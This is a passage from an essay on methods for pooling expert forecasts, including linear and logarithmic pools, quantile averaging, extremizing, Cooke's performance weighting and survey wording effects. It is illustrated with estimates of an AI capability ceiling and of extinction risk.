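If two experts' 10th percentiles are 4 and 8 orders of magnitude, quantile averaging gives a pooled 10th percentile of 6. One advantage of this rule is that it needs only a few percentiles from each expert, whereas an analyst using the other pools has to turn those percentiles into complete distributions. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, mentions that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts of the epidemic, adopted it.

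The result of quantile averaging depends on the scale. Medians of 10³ and 10¹⁵ average to 10⁹ if we average their exponents, but to 5 × 10¹⁴ if we average the factors themselves. Linear and logarithmic pools of whole distributions give the same result on either scale.

### What separates the linear and logarithmic pools

In the linear pool, the combined probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that outcome, a property statisticians call eventwise independence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that with three or more outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that has this property and also reproduces the experts' answer whenever they all agree.

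Without eventwise independence, a pooled probability can depend on which other questions we ask. An example in *Average probabilities, not log odds* fits the ceiling well. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities that the ceiling is low, medium or high. The first gives 50, 25 and 25 percent, the second 25, 50 and 25, and the third 25, 25 and 50. The linear pool gives each outcome one third. If we ask about each outcome separately and average the log-odds, each gets 32.5 percent, so the total is 97.5 percent. Pooling the full distributions logarithmically brings the total to 100 percent, but the probability of a low ceiling then rises from 32.5 to 33.3 percent only because we also asked about the other outcomes.

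Neyman gives an example in which eventwise independence is a disadvantage. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides nearly all the probability equally between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but both experts give that bed only 50 percent, so the linear pool does too. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95 percent.

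The logarithmic pool is also externally Bayesian, meaning that combining the experts' probabilities and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then combining. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 50 and 10 percent, and then learn of a finding that is three times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. Their initial odds are 1 and 1/9, with a geometric mean of 1/3, and the finding triples this to 1, or 50 percent. If the experts update first, their odds become 3 and 1/3, and the geometric mean is again 1. With the linear pool, the order matters. Combining first gives 30 percent, which the finding raises to 56 percent, while updating first gives 75 and 25 percent, with a mean of 50 percent.

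This failure is less damaging than it looks. The first expert thought the finding more likely than the second did, so the finding is also a reason to trust the first expert more. If we adjust the weights in proportion to the probability each expert gave the finding, they become 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 56 percent, as it should be. The logarithmic pool passes the test only if the weights stay fixed, as though we had learned nothing from the finding about which expert is better.

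Neyman and Roughgarden found a link between these pools and the two usual scoring rules. The link depends on the difference between a forecaster's score if the event happens and their score if it doesn't. This difference increases linearly with the stated probability under the Brier score and equals the log-odds under the logarithmic score. Averaging it across experts therefore produces the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score.

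The pool that matches a scoring rule also gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random. If two experts say 1 and 20 percent, the linear pool is 10.5 percent, and its Brier score is 0.009 better than the experts' average score, whether or not the event happens. The logarithmic pool is 4.8 percent, and its logarithmic score is 0.068 better than their average score, again in both cases. Under either rule, any other forecast would improve the score by less in at least one case.

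Someone who regards 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as very different forecasts therefore has a reason to choose both the logarithmic score and the logarithmic pool. This link between scores and pools doesn't establish which pool will be more accurate in practice. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends the link between the Brier score and the linear pool to a family of scores that includes the most common one for forecasts of quantities. Under every score in that family, the linear pool is the distribution closest, on average, to the experts' distributions.

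### Four experts on a small probability

Suppose four experts give an event probabilities of 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1 percent and 20 percent. The linear pool, which is the arithmetic mean, is about 5.3 percent, and the highest answer contributes 95 percent of it. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead. In base 10 these are about −6, −4, −2 and −0.6, and their mean of −3.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.07 percent. The linear pool is about 74 times as high. Even the median is ambiguous with an even number of experts, because the midpoint of the two middle answers depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or log-odds.

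The two pools are also sensitive to different experts' answers. If the lowest answer fell from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the linear pool would stay at 5.3 percent, while the logarithmic pool would drop from 0.07 to 0.013 percent. If the highest answer rose from 20 to 40 percent, the linear pool would almost double to 10.3 percent, while the logarithmic pool would rise only to 0.09 percent.

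### Two experts on the ceiling

Suppose two experts have log-normal beliefs about the ceiling, meaning their distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. One is centred on 10³ times today's level and the other on 10¹⁵, and both have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

The linear pool keeps both peaks and puts half the probability around each. The logarithmic pool multiplies the two curves and takes the square root, which leaves a single bell curve centred on 10⁹ with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale gives the same curve, because matching percentiles are always 12 orders of magnitude apart and the method takes their midpoint.

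The combined curve puts 90 percent of the probability between 7.4 and 10.6 orders of magnitude, but each expert gives that range a chance of only about 7 in a million.

Disagreement makes the linear pool wider. Its variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their centres, which here is 1 + 36 = 37, so its standard deviation is about 6 orders of magnitude. Cooke shows that the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the higher expert moved from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, the quantile average would shift upwards but get no wider.

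*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging experts' probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging their quantiles always give the same mean, but that quantile averaging gives a lower variance. This can be an advantage, because Krüger proves that if every expert states their uncertainty accurately, the linear pool is too wide, and quantile averaging is also too wide but less so. However, two experts whose ranges are this far apart have almost certainly not both stated their uncertainty accurately, because wherever the true ceiling is, at least one of them has missed it by six standard deviations or more. A narrow combined range is hardest to justify in this situation, and Cooke found that quantile averages were often overconfident in studies of real experts.

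The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging agree here only because both experts are equally confident. If the second expert has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude instead of one, quantile averaging still centres on 10⁹, but the logarithmic pool moves to 10^4.2, about 16,000 times today's level, because narrow curves influence it more than wide ones.

The logarithmic pool's peak in the middle also depends on how completely each expert rules out the other's view. A bell curve gives almost no probability to values 12 standard deviations from its centre. If each expert instead allows a 1 percent chance that the other is right, one expert has 99 percent of their probability around 10³ and the other has 1 percent, with a geometric mean of about 10 percent. The same is true around 10¹⁵, while both experts still give the middle almost no probability. After rescaling, the logarithmic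 pool has half its probability around each expert's estimate, like the linear pool. Quantile averaging still puts 98 percent in the middle, because at most percentiles one expert's answer is near 10³ and the other's is near 10¹⁵.

| Beliefs, in orders of magnitude | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ± 1 and 15 ± 1 | Peaks at 3 and 15 | One peak at 9 | One peak at 9 |
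| 3 ± 1 and 15 ± 3 | Peaks at 3 and 15 | One peak at 4.2 | One peak at 9 |
| 3 ± 1 and 15 ± 1, with a 1 percent chance that the other expert is right | Half at 3, half at 15 | Half at 3, half at 15 | 98 percent near 9, 1 percent each near 3 and 15 |

The small probabilities an expert assigns to values far from their best guess can therefore determine the shape of the logarithmic pool, but many experts never state them. An analyst who asks for a median and a 90 percent range, and then fits a bell curve, has in effect made up the probabilities that most affect the result.

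### The dispute over the logarithmic scale

Supporters of averaging log-odds argue that the linear pool wastes information. An expert who says 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million may have evidence a thousand times stronger, yet the linear pool barely changes. A single high answer can also dominate the linear pool. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 20 million.

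Another reader replied with a question that could produce the same ten answers. What is the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year? Nine people look at the length of the sequence and calculate 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and correctly says 1 in 10. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can give a good answer to both questions.

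Another reader simulated experts who check on a developing situation at different times, when nobody knows who looked last. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log-odds gives them more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it performed better across a wide range of settings. This is a good argument for averaging log-odds when extreme answers come from better information.

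Extreme probabilities don't always reflect strong evidence. In the essay's example, two experts predict the exact sequence of 20 coin flips. One thinks all sequences are equally likely, about 1 in a million each. The other gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. The second expert's probability for that sequence is less extreme, but the second expert is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Whether a low probability reflects strong evidence depends on what probability someone with no evidence would give.

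If one expert gives an event a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others say. Seven forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of zero for extinction from AI. An analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the choice affects the result. With four experts, using 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a billion lowers the pooled odds by a factor of 5.6.

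Distributions can also assign zero probability to some values. Davidson and Houlden's estimate, spread evenly from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, gives no probability to anything outside that range. If we combine it with the estimate of an imaginary expert who spreads probability evenly from 1 to 7 orders, the logarithmic pool puts all its probability between 6 and 7. If the imaginary expert stops at 5, the ranges don't overlap and the logarithmic pool is undefined. The linear pool keeps both experts' ranges in either case.

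Decisions often depend on expected values, which high estimates can dominate. Suppose the event in the four-expert example would cost $1 billion and a $10 million precaution would prevent it. With a probability of 5.3 percent, the expected loss is $53 million, so the precaution is worth buying. With 0.07 percent, the expected loss is $700,000, so the precaution isn't worth buying. If one of the four experts is right and we don't know which, the expected loss is the average of the losses their estimates imply, which is $53 million. Even if the other three had said zero, the 20 percent estimate would justify the precaution.

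The gap is much larger for the ceiling. In the example with two log-normal beliefs, the expected ceiling is about 7 × 10¹⁵ times today's level under the linear pool and 1.4 × 10¹⁰ times under the logarithmic pool, a 500,000-fold difference.

The arithmetic mean of probabilities can also give the wrong expected value. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution collapses at 5 percent and 0.05 percent, which imply average lifetimes of 20 and 2,000 years. If both experts are equally likely to be right, the institution's expected life is 1,010 years. The mean probability, about 2.5 percent a year, implies only 40 years, and the geometric mean of the odds implies about 200. It is safer to calculate the quantity of interest from each expert's estimate and then average the results.

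Midpoints on a logarithmic scale can also mislead readers. Suppose forecasters see a 40 percent chance that a disaster kills everyone, about 8.1 billion people, and a 60 percent chance that it kills one person. Averaging the logarithms gives about 9,200 deaths. None of the forecasters expects that outcome, and it makes a possible extinction seem only as deadly as a large earthquake. The median is one death, and the expected number is 3.2 billion.

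The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla, who recommends averaging log-odds in most cases, accepts part of this criticism and replies that the right rule depends on what kind of answer the experts give. If their answers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, at most one model is correct, and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is the right rule. If each expert has already weighed the other models and gives an all-things-considered view, Sevilla still prefers to average log-odds, though with less confidence than before.

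This distinction seems right, and it puts most estimates of the ceiling among the rival models. Someone who multiplies a figure for the brain by a series of guessed improvements usually hasn't allowed for the chance that the whole approach is wrong. Two experts who are 12 orders of magnitude apart and each have a standard deviation of one order clearly haven't taken each other into account. Asking each of them how likely the other's model is to be correct would turn their answers into all-things-considered views. In the example, the linear and logarithmic pools agree if each expert gives the other's model just a 1 percent chance, so asking this question before choosing a rule may be the most useful step.

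### Extremizing

An average always falls within the range of the experts' answers, but the right answer is sometimes outside it. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with all values equally likely. Two experts have each seen it land heads once, so both give a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. That is correct if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the correct probability is 3/4.

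Extremizing corrects for separate evidence by moving the pooled forecast away from the prior, which is the probability that the experts would have given before seeing any of it. For log-odds, the formula is

pooled log-odds = prior + d × (average − prior),

where the prior and the average are also in log-odds. With a prior of 50 percent, the formula simply multiplies the average by d. This is the usual form of extremizing. If d is 1, nothing changes. If n experts have completely independent evidence about whether the event will happen, the right value is n, because the strengths of their evidence add up. Real experts share much of their evidence, so the right value usually lies somewhere between.

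Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that would work tolerably well without knowing how much the experts' evidence overlaps. In their model, an adversary chooses what each expert knows to make the combined estimate as bad as possible. No rule can guarantee a useful result if the adversary can do anything, so they assume, roughly, that each new expert adds less the more experts we have already heard. Under this assumption, their recommended factor is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.48 for four, and it approaches the square root of 3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows.

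The benchmark is how much someone who knew everything the experts collectively know could improve on the prior. With two experts, simple averaging guarantees 71 percent of that improvement, and extremizing guarantees 76 percent. With seven experts, the guarantees fall to 25 and 31 percent. These are worst cases, and typical results could be much better.

The theory is about averages of numerical estimates and squared errors, so it could apply to estimates of the ceiling in orders of magnitude. Using the same factor for log-odds is an extrapolation. Both uses require a prior, and there is no agreed prior for questions such as human extinction. For the four experts with average log-odds of −3.15, a factor of 1.48 lowers the pooled probability from 0.07 percent to about 1 in 47,000 if the prior is 50 percent, but raises it to 1.7 percent if the prior is 1 in a million. The choice of prior therefore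 changes the result by a factor of about 800.

The case for extremizing estimates of the ceiling is weaker still if experts rely on the same figure for the brain's computing speed. Their evidence then overlaps heavily, and d should be close to 1.

Sometimes no form of averaging works. In another example from Neyman and Roughgarden, two experts each see the result of a different coin flip, and the question is whether the results differ. Each expert alone can only say 50 percent, but together they know the answer. Estimates of the ceiling may be similar. Suppose a neuroscientist knows how much computation a brain performs and an engineer knows how much a training run used. Neither can say much about the gap between the two amounts, and averaging their vague estimates would not help. If they share what they know, they can calculate the gap.

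### A number, a range or a record of two camps

The best way to combine estimates into a single number depends on how that number will be used. If people want a probability to multiply by a cost, and the experts may hold rival models, the linear pool is the better choice. If they want a typical value for the ceiling, the median or the geometric mean is more informative than the arithmetic mean, because the consequences of a ceiling depend mainly on its order of magnitude. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, progress starts to slow after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. Before that point, software improves about threefold with a ceiling of 10³ and about 300-fold with a ceiling of 10¹⁵, an average of about 160-fold. A ceiling of 10⁹, the geometric mean of the two, would give 32-fold. Using the geometric mean therefore understates the average improvement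 by a factor of about 5, even though it is 500,000 times smaller than the arithmetic mean of the ceilings.

For planning, the linear pool gives the safer range. In the two-expert example, its middle 90 percent runs from 1.7 to 16.3 orders of magnitude and includes both experts' best guesses, while the range from quantile averaging, 7.4 to 10.6, includes neither. But the linear pool can be needlessly wide when experts are well calibrated and differ only moderately. Planners should also see the shape of the distribution, since they might wrongly infer from the range alone that 9 is a likely value.

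When experts form two camps, it may be best not to combine their estimates. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, argues that large differences between experts can reveal different schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to work out each view's implications for the decision separately. For the ceiling, this would mean publishing each camp's distribution, the number of experts behind it, and the assumptions on which the camps differ.

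Reporting separate results becomes hard to manage when the ceiling is only one of several uncertain inputs. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* makes this point about medical forecasts that feed into larger economic models. Two views on each of five inputs produce 32 combinations to report. The linear pool is a practical solution, because drawing a value from it amounts to picking an expert at random and then drawing from that expert's distribution. Each run of the model then uses a ceiling that at least one expert considers plausible, and analysts who record which expert they drew can still separate the camps' results afterwards.

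## How the combination rules score on questions with known answers

Researchers have compared the combination rules on questions whose answers they could check, such as general-knowledge questions and predictions about world politics. On yes-or-no questions, the main rules usually score within about 0.01 of each other. The differences are larger when experts give ranges for an unknown quantity, a task closer to estimating a ceiling.

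### Yes-or-no questions

Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, tested ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students. Each group answered 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and each member gave a probability that their choice was right. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, the individuals' results averaged 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. The linear pool scored 0.219 and the logarithmic pool 0.215, so averaging the members' probabilities improved the score far more than switching from one pool to the other.

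In a larger sample of 856 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the geometric mean of the odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

| Questions | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, before discussion (Seaver) | 0.219 | – | 0.215 |
| General knowledge, after discussion (Seaver) | 0.212 | – | 0.222 |
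| Metaculus | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.116 |

On Metaculus, the arithmetic mean had a logarithmic score of 0.391, the median 0.380 and the geometric mean 0.370. The gap between the two means is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 51 percent instead of 50 percent. All three rules gave recent forecasts more weight than older ones, and this weighting improved the scores more than the choice of rule did.

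The geometric mean does not always score best. In *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities scored better than their geometric mean and a family of averages of the odds, regardless of how many forecasts were averaged.

Extremizing has a mixed record too. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from over 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of the odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and extremizing improved it further. The best factor lay somewhere between 1.16, which turns a pooled probability of 30 percent into 27 percent, and 3.92, which turns it into 3.5 percent. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose the factor, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

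Seaver tried extremizing by the equivalent of factors up to 10 but got the best score without extremizing. Members of the same group probably knew many of the same facts, so their agreement added little evidence.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts can be too close to 50 percent. A forecaster who is almost certain of something has much more room to err towards 50 percent than away from it, so random errors pull the mean probability towards the middle. Random errors don't shift the median this way, and arguably don't shift the mean of the log-odds either. But forecasters also give less extreme probabilities because each knows only part of what the group knows, and that affects all three averages.

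How much to extremize therefore depends on the forecasters, and they can change. By Metaculus's own measure, its users were 22 percent underconfident before 2020 but only 4 percent in the following period. In one test, an analyst repeatedly found the best extremizing factor for the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the results were almost the same as without extremizing.

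*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports a better result on Metaculus, where the factor that Neyman and Roughgarden derived beat every other method in the comparison, including Metaculus's own prediction. However, the winning version set the prior to the share of questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly when the forecasts were made.

### Ranges for unknown quantities

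In a second session, Seaver asked the groups questions whose answers were percentages, and each person gave a full probability distribution for each answer. If the distributions are well calibrated, half the true answers fall in the middle half of their distributions and 2 percent fall in the outermost 2 percent.

| | True answers in the middle half | True answers in the outermost 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
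| Individuals | 29% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 30% | 24% |
| Linear pool | 52% | 5% |

The participants were badly overconfident. The linear pool corrected most of this because it widens when participants disagree, while the logarithmic pool stayed almost as overconfident as the individuals. Although well calibrated, the linear pool scored only 0.005 on a scale where a perfect forecast gets 1 and treating every percentage as equally likely gets 0. The logarithmic pool scored −0.058.

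Cooke found a similar problem with quantile averaging in data from 49 studies of real experts. A statistical test at the 5 percent level rejected the calibration of the quantile averages in 28 studies, but rejected that of the equally weighted linear pool in only 2. Perfectly calibrated distributions would fail the test by chance in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies. At the stricter 0.1 percent level, the quantile averages still failed in 15 studies.

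Quantile averaging has done better elsewhere. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* presents evidence for it from professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* examines a related rule, which takes the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each value. This rule is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

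Estimates of the ceiling are probably more like Cooke's cases than economic forecasts, because experts on the ceiling get no regular feedback on how wide their ranges should be. This is a good reason to prefer the linear pool, even though the geometric mean of the odds did slightly better on Metaculus.

### Cooke's classical model

So far all experts have had equal weight. The statistician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. TU Delft's *Averaging quantiles* explains that the model combines the experts' distributions with a linear pool rather than averaging their quantiles.

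The analyst first writes seed questions, which come from the same field as the questions of interest but have answers the analyst knows or will know before the study ends. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, experts answered seed questions and estimated how the price of each type of food would change. They gave their figures to the facilitator in confidence, and the analysts kept the weights anonymous.

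Experts typically give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each question. If they state their uncertainty accurately, about 5 percent of the true answers fall below the first figure, 45 percent between the first and second, 45 percent between the second and third, and 5 percent above the third. To compare these expected shares p with the observed shares s on q seed questions, the analyst calculates

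D = 2q × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck. (It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with spreading the probability evenly over all plausible answers. The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, as the review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) also describes.

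Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, exactly as expected, so the calibration score is 1. The second expert is overconfident, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, and gets a calibration score of 0.006. Even if the second expert's narrower ranges give an information score three times as high, that expert gets less than 2 percent of the total weight.

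With 10 questions, the result is much less clear. A well-calibrated expert might have counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, for a calibration score of 0.83. The overconfident expert, with the same shares as before, has counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, for a score of 0.10. If the overconfident expert's information score is again three times the other's, the overconfident expert now gets 27 percent of the weight.

According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe also argue that 10 seed questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. They are not independent if several answers depend on the price of computer chips, because one wrong belief about chips can make all of those answers wrong.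 *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for such cases.

The scores seem to measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical institute had significantly better calibration and information scores on technical questions than their students. The same researchers compared Cooke's weights with equal weights and with the best expert alone in 45 studies. Cooke's weights came first in 27 of them and beat equal weights in 44.

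The figure of 44 out of 45 is less impressive than it looks, because Cooke and Goossens set the weights and scored the results with the same measure, calibration times information, and the same seed questions. A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and others to score the results. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that studies of this kind still favour performance weights over equal weights for accuracy, calibration and informativeness. It adds that all this evidence comes from estimates of quantities, not probabilities of events, which makes it more relevant to the capability ceiling than to the chance of extinction.

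The benefit of performance weighting seems to come mainly from narrower ranges. In Cooke's 49 studies, the calibration test rejected performance-weighted pools in 3 cases and equally weighted pools in 2, so performance weights brought no visible gain in calibration. In other kinds of forecasting, Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should in theory be better. One explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights from limited data, which introduces new errors.

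A recent test on AI models had a similar result. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) treats several language models as experts and uses seed questions to weight them separately for each subject. When all the models were strong, equal averaging was competitive. Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable models, because the seed questions showed which models were unreliable. Even a few seed questions helped, although more made the weights more stable.

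When a quantity could span many orders of magnitude, experts' information scores depend heavily on whether the analyst uses a logarithmic or an ordinary scale. Suppose the answer to a seed question could be anything from 1 to 10²⁰. Two experts give 90 percent ranges, each two orders of magnitude wide, one centred on 10³ and the other on 10¹⁵. On a logarithmic scale, their information scores are almost the same. On an ordinary scale, the expert with the lower estimate scores nearly four times as high, because a range from 100 to 10,000 is tiny next to one from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. An analyst who used the ordinary scale would therefore favour experts who give low answers, regardless of accuracy.

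Weighting can also nearly eliminate one side of a large disagreement. If one expert puts the ceiling at 10³ times today's level, a second puts it at 10¹⁵, and their scores on the seed questions give them 98 and 2 percent of the weight, the second view nearly disappears from the pooled distribution. This is reasonable only if doing well on the seed questions is good evidence of being right about the ceiling.

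### Discussion and the IDEA protocol

Experts can also improve their estimates by discussing them before an analyst combines them. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to get the benefits of discussion without forcing a consensus. As Hanea and colleagues describe it, participants first research the question and privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with their reasons. They then see everyone's anonymous estimates and reasons, and discuss why the event might or might not happen. Finally, each person privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates with a mathematical rule.

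There is some evidence that the second estimates are better. Hanea and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which participants who changed their estimates often made them more accurate, more informative or both. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), people estimated quantities such as the number of deaths from heart attacks, discussed some of the quantities online, and then answered again independently. Discussion made their estimates more accurate and closer together.

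But improving each person's estimates doesn't guarantee a better average. In Seaver's experiment, discussion improved individuals' Brier scores from 0.253 to 0.230, while the linear pool improved only from 0.219 to 0.212 and the logarithmic pool got slightly worse. The four formats, which ranged from exchanging written estimates to discussing openly until the group agreed, gave similar results. Even so, almost all participants said they would choose a format with open discussion for a real decision.

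Discussion did more harm to the ranges, raising the share of true answers in the outermost 2 percent of the linear pool from 5 to 16 percent. People had moved closer together and become more confident without becoming much more accurate, so their disagreement no longer made the pool wide enough. Seaver's participants had little separate knowledge to share, though, and experts on the ceiling from different fields would have much more to learn from each other. Keeping their first estimates would still be sensible, so that an analyst can check how much of the narrowing came from new information.

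Hanea and colleagues also compared 21 rules for combining such estimates. Participants predicted whether repeat studies would confirm 25 claims from psychology and the social sciences, and the rules' Brier scores on these predictions ranged from 0.11 to 0.15. On 155 questions about world events, the scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.10. An extremized arithmetic mean did best on most measures, while the plain arithmetic mean was often among the worst.

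Extremizing suited these questions because the plain average was already on the correct side of 50 percent more than 84 percent of the time. Hanea and colleagues also tuned the rule on questions with known outcomes. For the psychology and social science claims, their formula turns an average of 30 percent into about 6 percent. The same formula turns an average of 1 percent into about 1.6 in 100 billion, so a rule that works on ordinary questions can fail badly on small probabilities.

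### Very small probabilities and distant ceilings

Most tests use questions with moderate probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of a large US government forecasting tournament chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 percent. The choice of rule hardly matters in that range. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) uses forecasts of 166 political events that experts gave to two decimal places. The smallest probability above zero was therefore 1 percent, so experts could not express the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

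Checking very small probabilities takes an enormous number of cases. If a forecaster correctly gives each of a million independent events a probability of 1 in a million, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them happens. We would need about three million such forecasts, with no events, to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in a million.

Large errors are much easier to find than small ones. Suppose events that a forecaster calls 1 in a million happen 1 percent of the time. Across 300 independent forecasts, the chance that at least one event happens is 95 percent. If the forecaster were right, it would be only 0.03 percent, so a single event would be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are too low. Researchers could use this test to check whether experts who give tiny probabilities are wrong by a factor of 10,000, but not whether they are wrong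 by a factor of 2. The test doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

Seed questions for the ceiling would have to be about related quantities that researchers can measure soon, such as how much AI software efficiency improves over the next two years. The answers to questions about several companies' efficiency gains would probably depend on many of the same discoveries, so 20 such questions might be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent ones. A better set would also cover energy use, chip performance and the size of training runs.

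Skill on related questions may not carry over well. Many of Hanea and colleagues' participants took a quiz on statistics and research methods before predicting which scientific results would hold up, and their quiz scores correlated only weakly with the accuracy of their predictions. The gap between predicting two years of progress and estimating the ceiling is much larger than the gap between that quiz and those predictions. An expert who knows the current research well may accurately predict a threefold or tenfold gain, but the ceiling depends on methods that nobody has invented.

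Seed questions are more useful for finding overconfident experts than for choosing between rival views. If half the true answers about near-term progress fall outside an expert's 90 percent ranges, the expert's range for the ceiling is probably too narrow as well, and the analyst has a reason to widen it. But two experts could give identical answers about the next two years and still differ by 12 orders of magnitude on the ceiling, and then their scores on the seed questions would give no reason to prefer either estimate.

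## Surveys of experts, and how the wording of a question moves the answer

Rules for combining estimates take each expert's number as given, but the number can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The most extreme example comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risks. Bridget Williams describes the respondents as largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median 5 percent chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that AI causes this. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" instead. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

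### Percentages, odds and examples

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples given with the question. Respondents saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Both medians were slightly lower than the presidential example, so some respondents may have looked for the rarest event on the list and given a slightly lower probability.

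The odds format itself may also have lowered the answers. Most percentages people see are between 1 and 99, so 0.1 percent already feels tiny, while lotteries have made "1 in a million" familiar. A participant in the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* argued that people who think extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will write very different numbers in the two formats. Some respondents may have misread the question. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can take 1 in 700 for a bigger chance than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Anyone who made this mistake would have raised X to express a higher risk.

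Another participant proposed an experiment to separate the explanations, though apparently nobody has run it. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning, and answer in percentages. A second group would answer in odds but see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). Answers as low as millionths of a percent would point to the examples as the cause if they came from the first group, and to the odds format if they came from the second.

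The institute also didn't repeat the follow-up with experts or superforecasters. Its staff expected the change to affect them less, but the effect could still be very large. If the change lowered AI experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of six, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would fall from 3 percent to about 1 in 300,000.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Slovic and Monahan ran a related test on 137 forensic clinicians, reported in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*. The clinicians read short descriptions of eight invented mental patients and estimated how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. Half of them used a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The others had extra options for small probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 2 percent, and a single option for everything above 40 percent. The mean answer was 41 percent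 on the first scale and 19 percent on the second. When students judged 32 such cases, the means were 44 and 12 percent, so expertise reduced the effect of the scale only modestly.

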